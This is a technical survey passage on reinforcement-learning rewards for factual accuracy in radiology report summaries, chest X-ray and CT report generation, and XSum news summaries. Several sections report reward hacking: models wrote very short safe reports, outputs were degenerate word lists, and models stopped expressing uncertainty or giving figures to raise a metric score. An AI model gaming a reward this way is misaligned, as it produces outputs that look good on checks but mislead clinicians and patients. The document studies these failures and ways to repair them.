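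The reward is based on a reference, so it also never checks the summary against the findings. That would have required reliable labels for the findings, but the labeler is designed for impressions and was less accurate on the more detailed language of the findings. Later researchers found ways to compare the two sections. *RadHiera* (2025) uses a reward that is 1 if every diagnosis in the impression also appears in the findings and 0 otherwise, although its model writes the whole report, including the findings, from images.

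### Choosing among finished summaries

One can also leave the summariser unchanged, have it write several impressions and pick the best. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this with a more detailed list of facts called RadGraph. Each fact gives a word, its type and whether the word is related to another word. The type is either anatomy or an observation that is present, absent or uncertain. The RadGraph score applies the ROUGE-1 formula to these facts instead of to words.

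FactReranker works in four steps:

1. BART, a pretrained language model that the researchers had trained further on radiology reports, writes ten candidate impressions using beam search.
2. A program extracts the RadGraph facts from the findings and from each candidate.
3. A second model predicts from the facts in the findings which facts the radiologist's impression would contain.
4. The candidate that shares the most facts with this prediction becomes the summary.

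The potential gain was large. On chest X-ray reports from the public MIMIC-CXR dataset, beam search's top-ranked candidates averaged a RadGraph score of 44.3, the best of each ten averaged 60.1, and FactReranker's choices averaged 53.2. FactReranker also did better than a summariser that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning with RadGraph as the reward. In the table, CheXbert F1 is like the factual F1 of Zhang and colleagues, but uses a neural network as the labeler.

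| Method | ROUGE-1 | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 50.5 | 71.0 | 45.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with RadGraph | 52.0 | 74.9 | 48.2 |
| FactReranker | 55.9 | 76.4 | 53.2 |

Xie and colleagues did not ask radiologists to judge the results, and the RadGraph score is an imperfect substitute for their judgment. It covers many more facts than the CheXpert labels, including words for size and side, but it can fall because of a harmless change of wording. In one example, "Normal chest radiographic examination" scores 0 against the reference "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process", although the two mean much the same for the patient. The score can also miss serious errors. A fact doesn't record which other word the relation leads to, so "small left and large right effusion" has the same facts as "large left and small right effusion".

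Xie and colleagues also tried choosing the candidate that shared the most facts with the findings, which lowered the average RadGraph score to 38.2. They attribute the drop to the many facts in the findings that radiologists leave out of the impression. The findings support these facts, so the lower score doesn't mean that the chosen summaries contained more errors. FactReranker predicts what a radiologist would probably write, without directly checking whether the findings support it.

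### Source-based rewards for clinical trials

Tang, Cohan and Gerstein (2023), in *Aligning Factual Consistency for Clinical Studies Summarization through Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source. The first task was to write a clinical trial's conclusion from the rest of its abstract. The second was to write a review's conclusion from the abstracts of the trials it covers, about ten on average.

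Tang and colleagues first tested which checkers agreed with people. Two crowd workers and a medical student rated the factual consistency of 200 summaries on a ten-point scale. QuestEval and QAFactEval, which compare answers to questions, and DAE, which uses entailment, correlated best with these ratings on the first task. Tang and colleagues then used each of the three as a reward for a summariser called ConFiT and had people rate the new summaries.

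| Reward | Trials: correlation with people | Trials: human rating after training | Reviews: correlation with people | Reviews: human rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.3 | | 6.3 |
| QuestEval | 0.53 | 7.1 | 0.38 | 7.0 |
| QAFactEval | 0.55 | 7.3 | 0.31 | 7.3 |
| DAE | 0.57 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 6.3 |

For comparison, ROUGE had correlations of 0.27 and 0.08. DAE on reviews was the only reward that brought no improvement, and its scores also agreed least with human judgments there.

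The human ratings are hard to reconcile with the checkers' scores, which barely changed. With QAFactEval as the reward on trials, the QAFactEval score rose only from 3.835 to 3.849, while the human rating rose by one point. Scores for the four summarisers that Tang and colleagues compared earlier ranged from 3.64 to 4.41 on the same task. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the better ratings, so the raters may have responded to something else, such as style. The researchers themselves doubt whether the small gains in the checkers' scores reflect more accurate summaries.

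In one published example, the trials being summarized tested ondansetron, a drug against vomiting, in children with gastroenteritis. The original ConFiT summary reported that 58% of children on the drug did not vomit, compared with 17% on a placebo, but it attached a P value from a different comparison. After reinforcement learning, the summary omitted the P value and all other figures, and said only that the drug was effective and well tolerated. If the example is representative, as Tang and colleagues say, the model avoided errors partly by giving fewer details.

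The checkers' scores also conflicted with human ratings of GPT-3, which wrote its summaries without training on these tasks. People rated GPT-3 the most consistent of the four models, but QAFactEval and DAE both gave it the lowest scores. Using these checkers as rewards could therefore steer a model away from summaries that people consider accurate.

### How often language models get radiology reports wrong

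Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often language models add unsupported content when they rewrite radiology reports:

- *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a model that sorts the content of existing reports into templates.
- Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, asked four neuroradiologists to check summaries for patients that ChatGPT had written in October 2023.
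- Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained small models on 1,900 German reports about thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot after a stroke. They then checked impressions by the best four.
- Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, changed words in impressions and had several models explain the altered versions to patients.

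| Study | Output | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* | Completed templates | Content not in the report | 1.0% of X-ray reports, 1.5% of CT reports |
| Sunshine and colleagues | 30 summaries for patients | Fabricated findings | None |
| Eminovic and colleagues | 100 impressions per model | Hallucinated details, such as the wrong side | 23–25% |
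| Paschali and colleagues | 1,800 summaries per model for patients | Any finding, description or recommendation not in the impression | GPT-5-mini 28–30%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35–36%, MedGemma 41–42% |

The definition of an error explains much of the spread. Paschali and colleagues had two radiologists and GPT-5 assess 105 summaries by GPT-5-mini. At least two of the three found the same 100 hallucinations, which were spread over 66 of the summaries. Of these hallucinations, 45 were follow-up recommendations missing from the impression, and most of the rest were added explanations, details or statements about certainty. Only two were invented diseases, and counting only those would have lowered the rate from 63% to at most 2%. ChatGPT's rate may have been similar, since at 2% a sample of 30 summaries would contain no error about 55% of the time. The neuroradiologists in the ChatGPT study also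 considered some recommendations unnecessary but did not classify them as fabricated.

The choice of judge also matters. The table's rates for Paschali and colleagues come from GPT-5 alone, which found hallucinations in about 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries, less than half the share in the smaller sample. The radiologists did not provide a firm standard either, since their agreement with each other on hallucinations was 0.46 on a scale where random labelling can score up to 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1.

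The tasks also differed in difficulty. Filling in a template requires little new wording, and the most common fault in the weakest outputs was leaving something out. Paschali and colleagues deliberately made their material harder by replacing up to 16 terms per impression, for example "mild" with "severe" or "embolus" with "atelectasis", and some of the results made little medical sense. When they removed whole statements instead, GPT-5-mini's rate fell to between 14% and 18%, so its rate on ordinary reports may be lower than the table suggests.

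The thrombectomy models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. They also had to state details that are easy to confuse, such as the side of the body and the blood vessel. Errors about the side accounted for 45% of their hallucinations, and errors about the vessel for 31%. In one case, all four models omitted a bleed during the procedure and reported that there were no complications. The models' ROUGE scores were nearly the same, but when they stated how many attempts the doctors needed to remove the clot, one was right 76% of the time and another 41%.

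Paschali and colleagues found a similar weakness in larger models. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 8% of changes to diseases, but 24% of changes to anatomy, 22% to certainty and 21% to descriptions such as "substantial". A reward that only checks whether a condition is present would not correct most of these errors.

The share of summaries with hallucinations doesn't measure the risk to patients either. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark of reports with planted errors, radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they found to be clinically insignificant, even though its developers had intended every planted error to matter. A summary without invented content can also mislead. The neuroradiologists who checked ChatGPT's summaries found in 18% of their ratings that the summary underemphasized an important finding. One summary called a vertebral artery "a smaller artery in your neck".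 In 10% of the ratings, they thought the summary might lead a patient to a wrong conclusion.

Other recent evaluations give no comparable error rate because they compare the model's impression with the radiologist's. In *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians scored impressions by nine models against the radiologist's and found them mostly complete and correct but too long. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, scored impressions by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 using only ROUGE and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

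Language models do not yet reliably find such errors themselves. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of them as containing an error. When the error was a wrong location, it flagged 82% of the CT reports but only 49% of the MRI reports. Because every report contained an error, the test does not measure false alarms. The task was also harder in one way than checking a summary, because the model had no source to compare the report with. For example, if "left" replaces "right" in a report that mentions the side only once, nothing in the text reveals the mistake.

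## Chest X-ray reports: optimising clinical scores

Some systems write a radiology report directly from an X-ray image. This is not strictly summarisation, because the source is an image. A text-based checker cannot compare the report with the image, so researchers score it against a radiologist's report on the same image. The task is relevant here because researchers reused the factual rewards from radiology summarisation and optimised them with larger models and stronger algorithms, which exposed weaknesses in the rewards.

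Most of these systems write the findings. The radiologist's findings are an imperfect reference because, like the opening sentences in XSum, they draw on material that the model may not have. For example, radiologists often compare an image with an earlier one. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022), a model that had seen a single image reported "no relevant change". The model could not have known this, but the radiologist's report contains the same phrase, so a reward based on that report cannot treat it as an error. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem in its tests by using references without such comparisons.

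### Matching terms and checking for contradictions

Miura and colleagues introduced two rewards for this task in 2021. The first uses a program to extract the medical terms from the generated report and the reference, then computes the F1 score for their overlap with the same formula as ROUGE-1. Suppose the reference reads "Pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the model writes "No pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." The reward is 1 because both reports contain the same two terms, even though the model has reversed both diagnoses.

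The second reward adds an entailment model. For each term in the generated report, a program finds the reference sentence most similar to the sentence containing the term. The term counts only if the two sentences do not contradict. In the example, both terms fail this test and the reward drops to 0.

Delbrouck and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design. The program that picks out the terms was made for general medical text rather than chest X-rays, and the entailment model was trained on examples labelled by simple rules. They replaced both with RadGraph, which FactReranker also uses to represent facts.

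### The RadGraph reward

In the RadGraph dataset, radiologists marked 14,579 entities (words for body parts and observations) and 10,889 relations in 500 chest X-ray reports. The relations are of three types: one entity can modify another, an observation can be located at a body part, and one observation can suggest another. A neural network trained on these reports turns any new report into a graph, with entities as points and relations as arrows.

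Delbrouck and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that roughly corresponds to the report "Increased opacity in the right lower lobe suggests infection. No pneumothorax." An opacity is a pale area on the image.

| Entity | Type | Does an arrow start here? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| increased | observation, present | yes | modifies "opacity" |
| opacity | observation, present | yes | located at "lobe"; suggests "infection" |
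| right | body part | yes | modifies "lobe" |
| lower | body part | yes | modifies "lobe" |
| lobe | body part | no | |
| infection | observation, present | no | |
| pneumothorax | observation, absent | no | |

They tested three versions of the reward, all F1 scores. The simple version compares only the entities and their types. The partial version also requires that an arrow start at the entity in both reports or in neither. The complete version requires each arrow to have the same label and target, and counts the two arrows from "opacity" as separate facts, so the example has eight facts instead of seven.

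Three invented reports would score as follows against this reference report. The last line assumes that the network recognises the entities in the jumbled words but finds no relations between them.

| Generated report | Simple | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased opacity in the **left** lower lobe suggests infection. No pneumothorax. | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Infection in the right lower lobe with increased opacity. No pneumothorax. | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
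| Lobe infection right increased lower opacity no pneumothorax. | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Naming the wrong side of the body lowers the reward by about one-seventh in every version. The second report is close in meaning to the reference, but the two stricter versions score it well below the report that names the wrong side. The simple version gives the maximum reward to a list of words.

Delbrouck and colleagues expected the last problem even with the partial version, and warn that optimising such rewards alone encourages reports like "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They therefore gave the RadGraph reward and BERTScore a weight of 0.495 each, and the maximum-likelihood loss a weight of 0.01. Like Zhang, Merck and colleagues in their work on impressions, they used maximum-likelihood training first and then self-critical training.

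The table shows their results on 2,347 test reports from MIMIC-CXR. CheXbert F1 covers five common conditions.

| Reward | CheXbert F1 | Term match | Term match with contradiction check | RadGraph, partial | RadGraph, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 44.8 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Term match (Miura) | 56.7 | 39.5 | 34.8 | | |
| Term match with contradiction check (Miura) | 56.7 | 38.5 | 37.9 | | |
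| RadGraph, simple | 59.4 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
| RadGraph, partial | 62.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| RadGraph, complete | 51.4 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 23.8 |

The partial version raised CheXbert F1 by 17 points, although the reward did not use CheXbert. The complete version raised it by less than 7. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the complete version is too strict. Only 20% of the relations their model generated matched the reference exactly, and the rest earned no reward, even if they were partly right. Under the partial version's looser rule, 39% counted as correct.

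The best model almost never expressed uncertainty, a flaw that its scores do not show. The likelihood-trained model had reproduced only 3% of the references' uncertain observations, and reinforcement learning reduced this to zero. For 30% of the words that RadGraph's network had labelled as uncertain in the references, the best model stated the observation as definitely present or definitely absent. Uncertain observations are rare in the reports, so ignoring them barely lowers the reward.

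Two radiologists compared reports from the RadGraph partial-reward model and Miura's contradiction-check model on up to 100 images, looking at correctness, completeness and contradictions. Both preferred the RadGraph model on average, though not consistently. Both models were trained with factual rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much either reward improved on ordinary training.

### Stronger optimisation with GRPO

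By 2025, researchers were applying GRPO to language models that also accept images. Gundersen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on over a million pairs of X-rays and texts. During reinforcement learning, the model generated about 1.2 million reports, eight for each image.

Their main reward was RadCliQ, a composite score that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. RadCliQ combines the RadGraph score, BERTScore, BLEU (an older measure of shared word sequences) and the similarity between CheXbert's numerical representations of the two reports. It puts these on a common scale and adds them with weights chosen to match radiologists' judgments. The composite matches those judgments better than its components do alone. Lower values are better, so the reward is negative RadCliQ.

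For comparison, they trained the same model separately with three single rewards: BERTScore, the complete version of RadGraph, and GLEU, another measure of shared word sequences. They also measured GREEN, which was not part of any of the four rewards. GREEN uses a language model to list the matching findings and the clinically significant errors in a report.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph, partial | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters |
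|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 26.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph, complete | 22.8 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

The RadCliQ reward improved every score. The RadGraph reward improved only the RadGraph score, by about one point, and worsened all the others. It also cut the average report to 93 characters, roughly the length of "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The heart size is normal." With every condition weighted equally, CheXbert F1 fell from 30.5 to 18.4, so performance on the rarer conditions dropped sharply.

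Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. It is a strange case, though, because three other rewards raised the RadGraph score far more than the RadGraph reward did. This may partly be because they trained with the complete version of the score but measured the partial one, so the table doesn't show how much the reward itself rose. The policy may also have settled early on short, safe reports and stopped sampling the longer ones that would have scored better.

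GLEU has no medical component, yet it came within one point of RadCliQ on CheXbert F1 and beat it on GREEN. Zhang, Merck and colleagues had found something similar for impressions, where a ROUGE reward produced most of the gain in diagnoses. The lead on GREEN is less certain, because longer reports can raise GREEN scores and the GLEU reports were about a fifth longer than the RadCliQ ones.

Gundersen and colleagues also applied the RadCliQ reward to a general model with no prior training on X-rays. Its RadGraph score rose from 10.8 to 22.5, above the specialised model's score before GRPO. But its CheXbert F1 with equal weights rose only from 20.4 to 22.3, far below the specialised model's 30.5. The general model had evidently gained by learning the style of the reports, which it did much faster than it learned to recognise the rarer conditions.

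### Word lists that outscore readable reports

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the failure that Delbrouck and colleagues had warned about. The reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a heart of normal size and intact bones. One candidate report conveys all this in fluent sentences, though some of the wording differs. For example, it calls the cardiac silhouette "unremarkable" instead of saying that the heart is of normal size. The other candidate begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and continues in the same way.

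| Candidate | RadGraph score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Word list | 0.750 | 0.029 |

The readable report loses points for using synonyms, but the word list is not penalised for its lack of grammar. BLEU ranks the two correctly because it counts matching sequences of words.

The example shows what the score allows, but a trained model won't necessarily do it. When Guo and colleagues used RadGraph as the reward, the other scores rose a little. F1 on the CheXpert labels, for instance, went from 47.4 to 48.0. It reached 50.6 when the reward was BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words. Their KL penalty was about ten times as strong as that of Gundersen and colleagues, which may be why the RadGraph reward did less damage.

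They also tried the F1 score for the CheXpert labels as a reward, and training collapsed early every time. They blame the large differences in score between reports on the same image. A report usually has only a few positive labels, so one changed label can move the score from 0 to 1.

A reward based on word sequences often favours the same reports as one based on diagnoses. Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 images. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and the label score placed 76% of the reports on the same side of their group's average, and ranked the same report best for 62% of the images. These figures help explain why word overlap continues to work well as a reward, but they also mean that BLEU-4 trains the model in the wrong direction on diagnoses in about a quarter of cases.

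### The same reward on CT scans

RadGraph was also the weakest of several rewards that Lin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested for CT reports in *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis*. To measure the results, they turned each report into a list of abnormalities, each with an organ, a location, attributes such as size, and a degree of certainty. Doctors reviewed a sample of these lists and accepted almost all of them. The table shows how well the abnormalities in the generated reports matched those in the references, and how often the location was also right when an abnormality matched.

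| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 34.6 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 68.0 |
| RadGraph | 35.4 | 19.7 | 25.3 | 57.3 |
| ROUGE | 37.2 | 24.8 | 29.7 | 64.6 |
| Language model as judge | 38.2 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 68.9 |
| Their own | 40.9 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 70.2 |

The RadGraph reward still helped the model find more abnormalities, but it lowered the accuracy of their locations by 11 points, which is surprising because the score records body parts.

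Lin and colleagues attribute the weak result to RadGraph's poor separation of good reports from bad ones. They altered up to five abnormalities in real reports and tested whether each score ranked the altered versions by the number of changes. RadGraph ordered fewer than 80% of the pairs correctly, but ROUGE and similar measures ordered only about 65% to 75% correctly, so this test cannot explain why ROUGE was the better reward.

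Their own reward uses the same lists of abnormalities as the measurement, so its lead in the table comes partly from optimising what is measured. The comparison among the other three rewards doesn't have this problem. Their reward also contains separate penalties for missed and invented abnormalities. Putting more weight on invented ones gave a precision of 46.3 and a recall of 31.1, while putting more weight on missed ones gave a precision of 34.3 and a recall of 41.5. A developer who uses such a reward therefore also decides how many false alarms to accept for each additional finding.

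### Repair 1: combining several scores

The most common remedy is to combine scores with different weaknesses, so that a report that exploits one score does badly on another. For example, a list of words may score well on entities but scores badly on shared phrases. Such combinations include RadCliQ and the mixture of RadGraph and BERTScore by Delbrouck and colleagues.

*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested what the second score contributes. With CheXbert F1 as the only reward, the model's F1 rose from 38.5 to 51.4, without the collapse that Guo and colleagues had seen. But BLEU-4 fell from 9.4 to 4.6, so the wording had moved far from that of radiologists. With a BLEU reward added from the start, BLEU-4 was 8.1 and F1 was 51.0. Training for F1 first and adding the BLEU reward later gave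 the best result, with an F1 of 51.6 and a BLEU-4 of 9.7.

The choice of reward components also matters. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) tested several combinations on a small dataset from Indiana University in which most X-rays are normal. With RadGraph and RaTEScore, which compares entities by similarity of meaning, CheXbert F1 with equal weights fell from 5.3 to 3.6. When a CheXbert score was added to the reward, F1 rose to 6.1. Combining two entity-based scores apparently did not prevent worse performance on the rarer diagnoses.

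But a composite metric can only correct for errors that at least one of its parts detects. All the parts of RadCliQ compare the report with the reference, so none of them penalises a claim about an earlier image if the radiologist made the same claim.

### Repair 2: keeping the policy close to a good model

Instead of changing the reward, one can limit how far the policy exploits it. The KL penalty does this, but a fixed penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point even when it has improved. Guo and colleagues changed the penalty in two ways:

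- The strength of the penalty varies from report to report. If a report scores above its group's average and the starting model was unsure about its words, the penalty can fall to half its usual strength. If such a report scores below average, the penalty rises by up to a fifth.
- Every three passes through the data, training returns to the version of the model that has done best on validation reports. This version also becomes the new starting point from which the KL penalty measures distance.

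Without the second change, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. F1 on the CheXpert labels was 50.6 with both changes, 48.1 without the resets and 48.4 with a fixed penalty. The resets can only protect against faults that lower the validation score, which here consisted mostly of word-overlap measures, with a small weight on RadGraph.

### Repair 3: correcting reports during training

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose reports all receive the same reward, as when all of them state that a normal X-ray shows no abnormalities. This was true of 36% of the groups in Lu and colleagues' training data. They lowered the share to 17% by selecting X-rays on which the model's diagnoses varied between samples. With a fifth of the data, the model reached the same F1 as with all of it.

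Zhang, Malon and colleagues create the missing differences by editing. The model writes five reports for each X-ray, and a program makes a corrected copy of each with the help of the reference. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If a sentence contradicts the reference on a finding, the program replaces it with the reference's sentence. For example, "the heart is within normal limits" gives way to a sentence about an enlarged heart.
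2. If a sentence contains a finding that the reference lacks, the program replaces it with a sufficiently similar sentence from the reference.
3. If there is no similar sentence, the program deletes the faulty one.
4. If the report omits a finding, the program adds the reference's sentence at the end.

The five originals and five corrected copies form one group. A corrected copy usually scores higher than its original, so the update makes the corrected wording more probable. Zhang, Malon and colleagues also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, so that tiny differences in reward no longer have the same effect as large ones.

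The table shows their results on MIMIC-CXR for a model with three billion parameters. The reward was the sum of the first three scores.

| Training | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph | RaTEScore | GREEN (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 13.8 | 9.1 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Likelihood alone | 51.4 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 35.8 |
| Likelihood, then GRPO without the division | 54.7 | 29.6 | 54.6 | 36.3 |
| Likelihood, then the same with edits | 55.9 | 28.4 | 57.1 | 38.3 |

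GRPO alone failed because the untrained model mostly wrote that there were no findings. The corrections raised GREEN by two points, but the RadGraph score fell slightly even though it was part of the reward. The corrections need to be small, because when the program replaced whole reports instead of sentences, GREEN dropped to 31.1, below the result of likelihood training. Since the corrections are the radiologist's own sentences, they also bring back any claims in the reference that the image doesn't support.

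### Repair 4: measuring with a score outside the reward

A held-out metric, one that is not part of the reward, can reveal reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. In the experiment with the short reports, GREEN revealed it by falling almost six points. GREEN also separates two models by Lu and colleagues that both scored 51.6 on CheXbert F1, the rewarded metric. The model trained on all the data scored 31.1 on GREEN, and the one trained on a fifth of it scored 25.8.

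RadCliQ contains or closely resembles most of the scores that Gundersen and colleagues reported, so the gain of 3.6 points on GREEN, a more independent metric, is better evidence for their model than the larger gains on other metrics. The same caution applies to tests on new hospitals. Zhang, Malon and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR models on the Indiana reports without further training. Their model scored higher than the likelihood-trained one on CheXbert F1 for five common conditions (36.4 against 25.8), but almost the same on GREEN (64.5 against 64.2). They acknowledge that only further evaluation by people can establish whether the reports are better and safer.

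Labels from a different source are a harder test. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to reason about an X-ray and then list the diagnoses, without writing a report. They trained it on MIMIC-CXR images with CheXpert labels and tested it on two other collections. GRPO raised the F1 score by 23% on images from Stanford, which also had CheXpert labels, but lowered it by 19% on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose labels come from another program. The supervised training before GRPO had improved the NIH results.

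The experiment used only 1,000 images for reinforcement learning and about 500 in each test, but Berger and colleagues point to the same pattern in an Nvidia model trained on far more data. The two collections differ in both patients and labels, so either difference could have caused the drop. If the labels are responsible, the model had partly learned how one labelling program describes disease. Tests at new hospitals would not detect this if they reused the same labelling program, as the tests with CheXbert on the Indiana reports did.

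## News summaries rewarded for entailment by the article

Roit and colleagues rewarded summarisers for producing summaries entailed by the article. This reward suits XSum because most of its reference summaries contain facts that are not in the article. One T5 model trained on those references wrote that operating profits had fallen for the second year in a row, but the article reported only a recent fall and a warning from the year before.

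### The reward

The reward combines a KL term with the logarithm of $P(x \vDash y)$, an entailment classifier's estimate of the probability that the article $x$ entails the summary $y$:

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(x \vDash y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a T5 model trained on XSum by maximum likelihood, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL term. The classifier is the 11-billion-parameter T5 model tested in *TRUE*.

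Suppose the classifier gives one summary of the Harwick article a probability of 0.95 and another, which adds an invented cost, a probability of 0.05. Suppose also that training has already made the supported summary 20 times as probable as it was at the start and the unsupported one half as probable. The rewards are then as follows:

| Summary | $\log P(x \vDash y)$ | KL term before weighting | Reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
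|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close for repairs. | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.35 | −0.64 |
| The bridge will close for repairs costing £2 million. | −3.00 | +0.69 | −2.63 | −2.26 |

The supported summary leads by 2.28 at the lower weight and by 1.62 at the higher one. Doubling $\alpha$ mainly increases the penalty for moving far from the starting model.

According to the exact solution that DPO builds on, a policy trained to the optimum for this reward multiplies each summary's starting probability by $P(x \vDash y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The exponent is 9 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 for $\alpha = 0.2$. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.8 loses 87% of its weight at the lower setting and 59% at the higher, relative to one with a probability of 1. The reward therefore discourages even details that the classifier rates as probably supported.

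### One score for the whole summary

In each training step, the policy writes summaries for a batch of 32 articles, the classifier and the starting model supply the two terms of the reward, and the algorithm updates the policy and a value network, which predicts the reward still to come. The value network starts as a copy of the supervised summariser with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Its early predictions are poor, so Roit and colleagues trained it alone for 5,000 steps before using it to update the policy. A full run of the largest model took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

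The entailment reward is given only at the token that ends the summary, and every earlier token gets zero. This is because the classifier was trained on complete sentences, and an unfinished one such as "Engineers found cracks in all" makes no claim that an article could entail. With only one reward per summary, the algorithm has to determine which words caused a low score, a problem known as credit assignment.

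The value network can solve part of this problem. If it predicts a final reward of −0.3 after "Engineers found cracks in" and −2.3 after the policy adds "all", the drop of 2 points marks "all" as the mistake. The algorithm also applies some of the penalty to earlier words, multiplying it by 0.95 for each step back, so a word ten tokens earlier still gets 60% of it. If the prediction doesn't fall at the error, the penalty starts at the last token and spreads back from there, so it falls most heavily on the final words, whether or not they are wrong.

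Roit and colleagues note that checkers based on question answering could direct the penalty at the words behind a wrong answer, but are much slower. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) instead extends entailment to unfinished sentences. It defines the beginning of a sentence as entailed if some sensible continuation would make a sentence that the source entails. "Engineers found cracks in" passes because "two supports" could follow, but "Engineers found cracks in all five" fails.

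Harary and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to detect unsupported beginnings in summaries. On summaries whose hallucinations people had marked, it reached an F1 score of 47.6, compared with 33.3 for a version of MiniCheck. Its score was only 27.0 in the first third of a sentence, so a reward from this model would still miss many errors when they first appear. When they used the model to steer decoding away from unsupported words, a three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries as faithful as those of an eight-billion-parameter one. They left its use as a reward to future research. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests rewards for single tokens without testing them.

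### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ways of using the same classifier. The first was filtering, in which they removed every training pair whose reference summary the classifier rejected, leaving 60% of the data. The second used control phrases. They kept all the data but put a phrase before each article to indicate whether the classifier had accepted its reference summary. When the trained model summarised new articles, they always gave it the phrase for accepted summaries.

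The table shows the results for the largest model, T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. Q² is the checker that compares answers to questions.

| Training | Entailed, according to the classifier (%) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Control phrases | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 20.9 |
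| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The two reward-trained models also differ in temperature, which controls how often a model samples unlikely words. The model with $\alpha = 0.1$ had a temperature of 1, and the other had a temperature of 0.3. In further tests, raising the temperature and lowering $\alpha$ each increased the entailment score and reduced ROUGE, so the KL weight $\alpha$ accounts for only part of the difference between the two models' scores.

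Q², which was not part of the reward, rose by 14 points. The fall in ROUGE is a minor concern on XSum, because invented names and numbers occasionally match the reference by chance, and a summariser that stops inventing them loses those matches.

Eleven trained raters then judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered four yes-or-no questions and were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

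| Summary | Comprehensible | Fully supported | Captures the main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered data | 96.3 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
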